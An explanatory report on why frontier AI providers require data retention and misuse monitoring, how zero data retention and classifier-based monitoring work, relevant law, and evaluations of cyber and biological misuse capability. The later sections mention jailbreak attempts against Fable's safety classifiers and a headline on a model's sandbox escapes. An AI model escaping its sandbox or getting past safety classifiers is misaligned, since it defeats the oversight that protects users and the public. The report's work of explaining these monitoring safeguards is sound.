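# Misuse as the stated reason for monitoring and data retention on frontier AI models

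## What do retention, monitoring and zero data retention mean?

Companies that sell access to AI models often do misuse monitoring, in which software or people check how customers use a model for signs of prohibited or dangerous activity, such as an attempt to break into a computer network. Monitoring often goes together with retention, which means storing customers' inputs and the model's outputs after the provider has answered the request. Some business customers had contracts under which the provider kept neither inputs nor outputs. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made 30 days of retention a condition of using its most capable ones, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and gave the detection of misuse as its reason. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised in August to keep offering its frontier models (the most capable models available at a given time) to business customers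 without retaining their text.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an analyst at a bank wants to know why a payments program keeps failing. The bank is an enterprise customer, an organisation that buys access to an AI model under a commercial contract. The analyst types a question into a tool on the bank's network and pastes in two hundred lines of code. The prompt consists of the question, the code and any standing instructions the tool adds. The tool sends the prompt to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another without a chat window.

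The bank can call the provider's API directly or go through a cloud platform where it already rents computing, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The route affects who holds the text. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the data processor for its own API, but the cloud company is the processor on Bedrock and on the version of the Google service that Google manages.

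Next, a safety classifier scores the text. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, defines a classifier as an algorithm that processes inputs and outputs and assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), and runs several at once, each to detect one kind of harm. A high enough score flags the request as possible misuse. Within the same request, the provider's system can then stop the answer or add instructions that steer the model away from a harmful one. Anthropic's apps send a flagged Fable message to a less capable model by default, or pause the conversation if the user has turned that setting off.

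A flag only marks possible misuse. In human review, a person reads the flagged content to confirm or dismiss the flag. This is necessary because an analyst repairing payments code and a thief looking for a hole in it may send very similar prompts. At Microsoft, authorised employees review the content from secured workstations, fetching individual requests by ID with a team manager's approval each time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a small set of approved reviewers and a tamper-proof log of every access.

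If nothing stops the request, the model returns its answer, called the output. The model keeps no copy, which is why Microsoft calls its models stateless. A follow-up question generally works because the customer's software sends the earlier conversation along with it. Text remains after the request only if a company stores it.

Under ordinary business terms, OpenAI keeps what it calls abuse monitoring logs, which may hold prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days. Anthropic tells API customers in *How long do you store my organization's data?* that it deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, but that it may keep text flagged as breaking its usage policy for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Its developer documentation describes the default differently, saying that Anthropic does not retain conversation content unless a feature or a particular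 model requires it. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, the provider does not store the customer's text after returning the answer, with some exceptions.

Companies that store text normally encrypt it, which makes it unreadable without a secret value called an encryption key. The company storing the data usually holds the key. With customer-managed keys, the customer controls the key and can withdraw it, after which nobody can read the stored copy.

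### Storing, scanning, reading and training

That request involved three separate acts: software scanned the text, a company stored it, and a person may have read it. A fourth act, training, uses the text to adjust how a model behaves later. Public argument about "data retention" tends to treat all four as one, although providers control them with different settings and sell them under different terms.

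Bedrock's settings separate storage from human review. AWS's *Data retention* lists the modes in order of permissiveness. In "none", AWS writes nothing to durable storage. In "default", the policy of the particular model applies, and AWS may store text but does not pass it to the model's maker. In "aws_review", AWS may store the text and its staff may read it. AWS also publishes a ready-made policy for companies that accept storage for abuse detection but cannot permit anyone to read their content. Companies that adopt this policy lose access to models whose makers require human review, such as Claude Fable 5. Choosing "aws_review" permits storage but does not cause it. If a bank chooses that mode and then calls Claude Opus 4.8, which does not require human review, AWS stores none of the text.

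As recently as April 2026, AWS normally ran classifiers over inputs and outputs on Bedrock without storing them or having anyone read them. Microsoft still offers approved customers something similar, called modified abuse monitoring. Its software reviews prompts and answers as they pass, but Microsoft does not store them for human reviewers. However, if a customer's traffic shows signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access, and may ask it to accept human review to avoid this.

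Companies may also store data for reasons unrelated to misuse. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations and API content that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company kept this material in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, only for legal purposes, and did not change its training policies. The obligation to preserve new data ended that September.

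A provider can store text and scan it with software while barring its own staff from reading it. OpenAI reserves the right to move ZDR customers to this arrangement for particular models. It would then hold their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and exclude it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. A promise that staff cannot read the text does not mean that the text stays encrypted throughout. In *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, the education company DeepLearning.AI points out that software must decrypt the text to scan it, regardless of where it is stored or who is barred from reading it.

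Of the four, human reading depends most on the others, because a reviewer needs a copy to read. But that copy only has to include the text under review, not everything the customer sent. Under another OpenAI arrangement, called Safety Retention, the company may keep and read only the content that its classifiers flag as a potential violation. How much is kept varies by provider, even on one platform. According to a more recent version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS retains only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, but all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

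Training also requires a copy of the data, but not a misuse scan or a human reader, and a company can store data without training on it. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and it kept 30-day logs throughout. Anthropic likewise states in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and that it did not adopt the 30-day rule out of a wish to do so. This may do little to reassure a hospital or a law firm, because a client's file is still on someone else's server, where an attacker might steal it or a court might demand it.

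### What zero data retention leaves out

Anthropic defines ZDR as not storing prompts or responses "at rest" after it has returned the answer. Data at rest is data in storage, as opposed to data in memory while a computer works on it. OpenAI keeps two kinds of record for ordinary customers, the abuse monitoring log and application state. Application state is whatever a feature has to save to work, such as an earlier response that the customer wants to retrieve. OpenAI's version of modified abuse monitoring leaves the customer's content out of the logs. Its ZDR does the same and also removes the option of having OpenAI save responses on the main endpoints. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that OpenAI's personnel cannot review ZDR content, and that OpenAI does not train on enterprise data unless the customer opts in.

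Not everyone uses the term "zero data retention" so strictly. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, warns in its guide to generative AI that a provider may run the model in zero-retention mode and still keep separate abuse logs, often for 30 days, which human moderators may read. A lawyer who hears the term from a vendor therefore has to ask which records it covers.

Even on the strict definition, a good deal happens to a ZDR customer's text, and some records survive it.

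Checks made during processing continue under ZDR. Anthropic has allowed some customers to use Fable models under ZDR for a limited time, and states in *Covered Models* that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all of that traffic. Anthropic also retains classifier results under ZDR agreements so that it can enforce its usage policy. For example, it may know that a bank's account set off a cyberattack classifier eleven times in a week without having the text of ordinary requests made in between.

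Billing and usage records also remain. OpenAI classes these, along with account details, as "system data", which includes no customer content.

Some features cannot work without storage, and ZDR does not cover them. Anthropic's batch service, which processes many requests and returns the answers later, keeps data for 29 days. Files that a customer uploads stay until the customer deletes them or they expire. When Claude runs code in one of Anthropic's containers, the data can stay for up to 30 days. Anthropic's API may not return an error when a ZDR customer uses one of these features, so a developer at the bank may not notice that the data is being stored. In the enterprise version of Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic switches off certain features that require storage. The bank's ZDR also does not cover sessions where a developer signs in with a personal account. Anthropic cannot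 do much about this, but the bank can configure the tool to prevent it.

The last exceptions concern law and misuse. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its scanner flags them as possible child sexual abuse material, because American law requires it to report such material. Anthropic may keep data where the law requires, and may hold the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, even under ZDR. However, a court order to preserve records cannot cover text that a company never stored. OpenAI gave this reason in 2025 when it told its ZDR customers that the order in the New York Times case did not affect them.

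Anthropic's exception for flagged sessions already let it keep conversations that a classifier had caught under ZDR. It could not go back and compare conversations that no classifier had flagged at the time, because it had not stored them. OpenAI describes the same gap in its own systems, where the existing ZDR-compatible checks judge each interaction on its own. The new retention rule, and so the dispute over it, is mostly about this unflagged text, nearly all of which is presumably innocent.

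### Consumer accounts and business accounts

Storage has always been the default for personal accounts. ChatGPT saves a conversation until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for removal within 30 days, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI may also keep "temporary" chats, which never appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic's consumer terms are much the same, but if users allow their chats to improve Claude, it may keep the data in de-identified form for up to five years, according to *How long do you store my data?* The Decoder reported that when Anthropic introduced this choice in 2025, users who objected had to opt out, and that the change did not apply to business plans or to API access through partners such as Bedrock.

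Individuals cannot get ZDR by upgrading their subscription. OpenAI's ZDR controls do not extend to its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, as Axios noted in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Organisations apply for ZDR, and both companies decide who gets it. OpenAI's ZDR customers also accept responsibility for ensuring their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

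When Anthropic announced that it would retain text from its most capable models for 30 days, very little changed for most of its users. It told consumers that the rule did not affect them, since it already stored their conversations. Businesses on standard terms had nothing to configure. The rule affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic, or a cloud platform, to keep nothing, and these tend to have the most sensitive material. In describing its talks with customers, Anthropic mentions privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports, all of which are subject to rules about who may see them. A company that lets another vendor store such data may also have to notify its own customers and amend its contracts with them.

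Providers say they cannot safely offer their most capable models without reviewing stored records of use, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Many of the customers who had negotiated to have their data deleted say they cannot allow it to be stored.

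## What do providers require, and how have the rules changed?

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Organisations had to accept 30 days of data storage to use either model on any platform. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that month that the rule overrode existing zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Customers with these agreements could either accept storage or stay on older Claude models. By December, Anthropic had exempted some customers and changed who holds the data for others, but the rule remained.

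### Anthropic's rule

Whether the rule applies depends on the model, not on who the customer is. Anthropic applies it to what it calls Covered Models, which in its judgment are much more capable than earlier models in areas such as software engineering or cybersecurity, and more dangerous if misused. It lists six: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, designated on 9 June; Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 31 August; and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The list includes no numerical threshold, so customers cannot work out beforehand whether the next Claude model will be on it.

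Fable and Mythos models with the same number share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Any commercial customer can use Fable, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners. According to Forrester, at launch these were the US government, approved biology researchers and the partners in Project Glasswing, through which companies test Anthropic's strongest models against their own systems.

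Software examines the stored text by default. Staff may read it only in limited circumstances, and Anthropic logs every access. Eligible customers can control the encryption keys and receive audit logs of access to their data. Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless it has flagged the text or must keep it by law. In June, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years, which is also its limit for flagged text from its other models.

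Anthropic's list of Covered Models gives 30 days as the minimum retention period ("at least 30 days"), whereas AWS and Google give it as the maximum on their platforms. The difference may not matter for unflagged text, since Anthropic also promises automatic deletion after 30 days.

Anthropic's help page on the rule says only that the storage supports Anthropic's "safety work" (the June version said "trust and safety purposes"). It has never included a promise not to train on the stored text. When Anthropic announced changes to the scheme in September, it promised that it "never will" train on enterprise data without explicit permission. Forrester had told its readers in June that Anthropic would not use the stored data for training.

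### What Anthropic changed in the text

Anthropic has rewritten parts of the help page since June without listing the changes, whereas Microsoft's equivalent page ends with a dated change log. Two of Anthropic's edits affect what a customer can expect.

One change concerns who may read the data. The original version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed employees to read a conversation only if it was flagged for "potential serious harm" or if the customer asked them to in writing. The current version begins with a firmer statement, that by default no Anthropic personnel can read retained conversations. It then allows human review through "a controlled access path", and gives a flag for "potential harm" as an example of when this might happen. The page therefore no longer gives a complete list of conditions, and the harm in its one example doesn't have to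 be serious. Anthropic also removed a statement that its reviewers' tools prevent them from exporting, copying or downloading what they read, though it may well still use such tools.

The other change concerns deletion. In June, Anthropic would keep data beyond 30 days if it was "part of a safety investigation" or if the law required it. Now a flag from its automated systems is enough. An investigation presumably involves a person who has decided to look into something, while a classifier can flag an innocent request within a second. The number of additional conversations that could be stored for longer depends on how often the classifiers flag innocent work. Anthropic calls such cases "rare" on its page but gives no figure.

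A copy of the page that Anthropic published under the new title shows that both changes were in place by late July, so they were not part of the September concessions. The edit on deletion may have been a correction. If, in June, Anthropic was already keeping flagged text for up to two years, as PYMNTS reported, then the original page described the exception too narrowly. That does not explain the edit on human access. The old deletion test also remains in Anthropic's list of Covered Models, which still refers to "a safety investigation". A customer for whom the difference matters would need to settle it in its own contract.

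Anthropic made a smaller edit to the lines about cloud platforms. It changed the June wording that data retained through Amazon Bedrock "stays in your AWS environment" to the current "stays in AWS". The new wording is more accurate because AWS, not the customer, holds the retained data under the 30-day rule.

### Where the text goes on each route

A customer that buys directly from Anthropic turns on retention for a workspace (a division of its account), and Anthropic stores the text. The customer's other workspaces can keep ZDR but cannot use Covered Models. Claude Platform on AWS, which is Anthropic's own service sold through Amazon, works the same way, and Anthropic handles the retained data.

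Amazon and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts from the first day of whether customer data would leave AWS when the models were used through Bedrock, Amazon's service. According to Anthropic's help page, the data would stay in AWS, but AWS warned customers in its 9 June launch post that once they opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". AWS's technical documentation from mid-June agreed with the launch post. To call Fable 5 or Mythos 5, customers had to select the "provider_data_share" mode, under which AWS would share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic to be stored for up to 30 days.

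InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported the terms on this basis. It noted that for every earlier model on Bedrock, the text had stayed inside AWS and the model's maker had never seen it. AWS is the better authority on how it handles its customers' data, so the early reports were right about the terms in June, and Anthropic's page was wrong or at least premature.

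It is less clear how much text reached Anthropic this way. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US government export control directive. Amazon later announced that Fable 5 was back on Bedrock, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* confirmed that it worked. The terms changed at some point between mid-June and 1 September, when AWS introduced Fable 5.1. By then, customers had to select the "aws_review" mode, under which the text stays inside AWS's boundary for up to 30 days.

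AWS now labels the old sharing mode "legacy" and says it does not share content with model makers "today", which leaves open whether it did so in June. Customers who selected the old mode can keep it and still use Fable. AWS advises them to switch, and they have good reason to, because the old setting still gives AWS permission to share their text.

AWS has also described its human review in two ways. In early November, AWS said it reviewed only traffic that a classifier had flagged. In documentation from later that month, it said it may review the text of "any request" to Fable. The difference could be loose drafting, but a bank deciding whether to send client files through Bedrock would want to know which statement is correct.

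For Bedrock customers, AWS now stores the text, scans it and reads it where necessary. Anthropic no longer stores the text and does not receive it, but still requires storage, scanning and any necessary review as a condition of access to the model.

The conflict remains on Google Cloud. Google Cloud classes all versions of Fable and Mythos as "Advanced AI" and keeps logs of every prompt and response for up to 30 days, in the region the customer chose for its project. The customer's own encryption keys do not protect these logs. Before anyone can use such a model, a person with authority to bind the organisation must accept a safety addendum, once for each project. Anthropic states that the retained data stays in Google's cloud, but Google's terms require customers to "enable sharing this data with Anthropic" to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

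That sentence may be out of date, since Google Cloud had the same one in August and it does not mention the 5.1 or 5.2 models. But Google has since edited the surrounding text in a way that suggests the sentence still applies. In August, the text named only Google as running automated tools over the logs, and it now names "Google and Model Providers". Under the published terms, a customer should assume that Anthropic can receive the customer's Fable 5 text from Google until one of the two companies states otherwise in writing.

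Microsoft Foundry is the simplest cloud route. According to Microsoft, Anthropic hosts the Claude models sold there and is the data processor, so Anthropic receives the text in any case. Customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription, the account unit in Microsoft's cloud. An organisation with ZDR has to create a new subscription to use Fable.

### From the June rule to the November beta

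For twelve weeks after the launch, Anthropic offered ZDR customers no general way around the rule. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer ZDR for its frontier models. It said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content, but did not name Anthropic. OpenAI also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system meant to detect misuse across several requests without letting OpenAI staff see the text. It was testing PSP with early customers and planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September.

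Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic would soften its own rule. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps the text in cloud storage that the customer controls, where Anthropic's software scans it for misuse. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November and then added it to this temporary arrangement.

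EFS was in public beta by 25 November, when *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described it. Customers can use it on Anthropic's own platform, both AWS routes and Google Cloud. On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. Under EFS, nobody may use the text to train models or classifiers, which is more specific than the general promise Anthropic made in September.

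### Who is still under the rule in December 2026

Under Anthropic's published terms, all Mythos customers are subject to data retention. The temporary zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement names Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 but no Mythos model. This is consistent with the rule's purpose, because Mythos lacks some of Fable's safeguards. EFS may eventually change this. AWS (2026) wrote in September that EFS would let eligible customers use "Covered Models", a category that includes Mythos, but its longer post on Fable 5.1 mentioned only Fable. The government bodies and companies with access to Mythos may also have private terms with Anthropic.

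The rule also covers most Fable customers. It changes little for those on standard business terms. For former ZDR customers, the effect depends on whether Anthropic or their cloud company has accepted them as eligible for EFS. Anthropic says EFS is for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult for Anthropic to hold their data, but it publishes no precise test. Anthropic or the cloud company contacts customers that qualify, and others can fill in a form. A ZDR customer that has heard nothing has to accept 30 days of storage or do without Fable.

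The temporary arrangement exempts eligible customers from the rule only for their "own internal business applications". A bank could use Fable under ZDR to check its own code, for example, but would need separate terms to put Fable inside a product it sells to other companies. Anthropic lets the makers of some such products offer ZDR to their own business customers, under terms agreed with each maker. Anthropic can also change or withdraw the temporary arrangement, and gives misuse as one reason it might do so.

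The exemption is temporary. Anthropic describes it as a transition to EFS but gives no end date. AWS told Bedrock customers that it would run through 31 December 2026, after which AWS would retain all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days. EFS lets customers keep the retained data in their own cloud accounts instead. Unless Anthropic extends the exemption, every customer who uses a Covered Model in 2027 will have its prompts retained under one of these arrangements.

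### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft require

AI companies commonly store business customers' text for 30 days. Anthropic's June rule differed in that customers could not opt out of it for the company's best models. The table below compares Anthropic's current terms for Fable with those of its main competitors.

| Provider and models | Stored by default | Is ZDR available? | Human review | Main exceptions |
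|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All text, for 30 days | Temporarily, for eligible customers' internal use | Possible when text is flagged | Longer storage for flagged text or where the law requires it |
| OpenAI: models on its own API | Logs of all use, which may include text, for up to 30 days | Yes, with approval | None for ZDR text | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, even under ZDR |
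| Google Cloud: most of Google's own models | Prompts that need investigation after a classifier detects suspicious activity, for up to 90 days | Yes, if the customer avoids or turns off certain features | Possible for flagged prompts | Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging |
| Google Cloud: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Google may log prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Google calls the logs "ZDR-aligned" for customers with a master agreement | Only for customers on Google's standard online terms | No opt-out listed |
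| Microsoft: models it sells directly, including OpenAI's | A sample of text, if signs of abuse appear; no period stated | Through "modified abuse monitoring", with approval | Possible for flagged text | Severe or recurring abuse may lead to limits on access |

OpenAI's default is much the same as Anthropic's, and OpenAI may also keep logs longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. The main difference is that approved customers can have ZDR on OpenAI's strongest models as a standing arrangement, though OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for specific customers.

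A customer that buys OpenAI's models through another company may get different terms. On Bedrock, AWS retains only the traffic that a classifier flags. Google Cloud by default logs all prompts, uploaded files and responses for up to 30 days, in Google's storage in the United States. *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, from Google Cloud, warns that a ZDR approval for OpenAI's own API does not carry over. The customer has to apply again through Google, and OpenAI decides whether to approve the request. A company with a ZDR agreement with OpenAI could therefore still have all the prompts that one of its teams sends through Google stored.

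Google treats its own models more leniently, with one exception added since August, a category called "Google Frontier Models". Its only member so far is Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Google may log everything a customer sends to this model and everything the model returns. Software then breaks the text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that can be compared with one another, and looks for patterns of use. The logs are stored in the customer's own environment. If the customer has a master agreement, no Google employee may read them, so Google says they meet "ZDR standards". They would not meet the stricter definition Anthropic and OpenAI use.

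Google's policy is similar to Anthropic's, but it covers only one specialised model and does not let Google staff read the logs of larger customers. This is some evidence that Google also thinks the riskiest models need a stored record, but it is weak evidence for a rule as broad as Anthropic's, which covers a general-purpose model that businesses use for ordinary office work.

Even with its ordinary models, Google stores some customer data for reasons unrelated to misuse. On supported models, it saves data derived from the customer's prompts in durable storage for up to 24 hours by default, to answer later requests faster. A customer that wants nothing stored must turn this off. If the customer uses Google Maps to supply facts for an answer, Google stores the prompt and the output for 30 days, and the customer cannot opt out.

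Microsoft's page on the models it sells directly does not specify how long it keeps the text it selects for human review. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, put the period at up to 30 days in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, and a more recent guide from IntuitionLabs, which advises life-science companies, gives the same figure. For customers in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there. An approved customer can confirm that storage for abuse monitoring is off by checking that "ContentLogging" in its account settings reads "false". These terms do not apply to Claude, even though Microsoft sells it through the same service.

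### Does any law require this monitoring?

Anthropic's rule is company policy. Anthropic does not cite a legal duty for it, and describes it as "a conservative approach" to a new class of model. AWS likewise tells its customers that the model's maker requires human review as a condition of access. The companies' conduct also suggests that American law does not oblige them to store prompts, since OpenAI offers zero data retention on its frontier models and Anthropic exempted selected customers starting in September.

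The clearest legal duty concerns child sexual abuse material. Federal law (section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code) requires online service providers that learn of apparent material of this kind to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house that passes reports to the police. Providers must also preserve the contents of the report for a year. The section does not require them to monitor users or search for such material, so companies that scan for it do so by choice.

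This duty is why OpenAI's ZDR terms make an exception for flagged images. AWS runs similar checks on images in Bedrock. It may block the request, and it may store the flagged image solely to determine whether it is abuse material. The exception is too narrow to justify storing other customer data, such as a bank's source code, for a month.

The EU's AI Act goes further than American federal law, but it does not prescribe retention either. It requires the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones) to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. A company can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard, and privacy-preserving logging as one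 way to monitor a model after its release. The code sets no minimum period for keeping customers' prompts and does not require anyone to read them. A provider could cite it to support misuse monitoring in general, but not to support storing data for 30 days.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Neither law requires developers to store or search what their customers type. However, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own framework. A company that included misuse monitoring in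 its framework would therefore have a legal reason to continue it, even though the commitment was voluntary.

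## What misuse do providers fear from the most capable models?

No law requires Anthropic to store its customers' prompts, so the case for its 30-day rule depends on what people could do with its best models. Anthropic worries about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, fraud, criminals using stolen customer accounts, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Researchers have measured what the models can do in cybersecurity and, less directly, in biology, but for fraud and stolen accounts Anthropic reports attempts without giving figures. For all of these risks, any estimate of the harm that would occur without monitoring is a forecast.

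### Why the worry grows with capability

When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic argued that much advanced use of AI is dual use, meaning that the same answer can be useful to a security professional or a biologist and dangerous if given to someone else. This matters mainly for strong models, because a weak one gives neither person much help. Anthropic is concerned about "uplift", where a model helps someone cause serious harm in ways that a search engine or other source could not.

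Newer models also do more of the work themselves. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running a program and reading the result, until it finishes a task. Someone who gets advice from a chatbot still needs the skill to follow it, but an agent supplies much of that skill.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete alone, based on how long a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview (the restricted model that preceded Mythos 5), then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least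 eight hours, on every attempt. AISI's tasks are now too short to measure the best models' limits precisely.

One person can also run many agents at once to do work that would otherwise take a team of skilled accomplices. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for an attempt at a simulated network attack. That many tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000 at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), depending on the mix of input and output. Ten attempts would cost ten times as much but need no more expertise. The prices aren't evidence that anyone is doing this, but they explain why Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers mainly on long agent tasks, which it regards as the route to widespread abuse.

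### Cyberattack

Most of the measurements concern exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into control over someone else's computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the test report released with them, describes a test that used known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5, a model outside the retention rule. This was an easy setting, because Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws and the test left out the browser's outer layers of defence. The 98% success rate therefore does not apply to an up-to-date browser. In another test, on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Mythos 5.1 gained full control in 222 of 410 runs.

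In a harder test, the models had to find flaws in fully patched open-source software with no hint of where to look. Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Mythos 5 (80.0%) and Opus 5 (79.4%). It took control of the program's execution, which earned the top grade, on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5. The three models are therefore about equally good at finding flaws, which is what defenders need most, but the Mythos models are better at turning flaws into attacks. This is a fair reason to treat them as a separate class, though the difference is small in absolute terms because the test had roughly 830 starting points.

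An exploit is only one step in an attack on a company. AISI tests the whole sequence on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model must move from one machine to the next. In these tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. In an earlier round, it had succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

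The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. A real company has staff and software looking for intruders, and AISI says its results do not show how the models would do against them. It plans to add active defences to later tests.

Anthropic sorts models into two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods but depends on people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model conducts whole operations alone, develops new attacks and adapts when defenders respond. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, though closer to Tier 2 than its predecessors, and has not seen it invent a new kind of attack. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the November model is even better at finding vulnerabilities.

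All these results describe models running without Fable's safeguards. When Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same kinds of task, its classifiers consistently passed the work to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 did about as well as Opus 4.8 would have. To get Mythos-level help with an attack, a Fable user would have to get past the classifiers, which is called jailbreaking. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would work on nearly any request. AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. By September, Anthropic described jailbreaking Fable 5.1 as extremely difficult but not impossible.

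The fear about an ordinary Fable customer is therefore narrower than the capability figures suggest, and depends on how likely a jailbreak is and how long it would last before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic wrote in September that it had seen "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse of AI models over the previous few months, including sophisticated cyberattacks. It did not say how many attempts it had seen or whether any involved a Mythos-class model.

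### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the world's few leading specialists, whom a well-funded group would otherwise need to develop a new type.

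Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1, like its previous models, as having reached CB-1, but the system card is inconsistent about how certain this is. The summary presents Anthropic's judgment that the model has these capabilities, while the detailed section says that it is hard to be fully confident and that the classification is conservative. The classification is better read as a precaution than as a finding. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and in November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

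Specialists tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with a version of Mythos 5.1 that had most of its safeguards removed, then rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third found it nearly useless and gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the score for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer.

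The testers also found serious errors. Some of the model's quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some were guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while the others kept working from them. This weakness would most hinder novices, the users CB-1 is about.

Mythos 5.2 did moderately better. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants working on a virus problem said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no team's report, with this model or an earlier one, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each system card, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but is not convinced that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He also wants Anthropic to say what score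 would have crossed the threshold, which outsiders would need to know to check the verdict.

These exercises take place on paper or at a computer. Making a weapon also takes laboratory skill, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested directly. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running.

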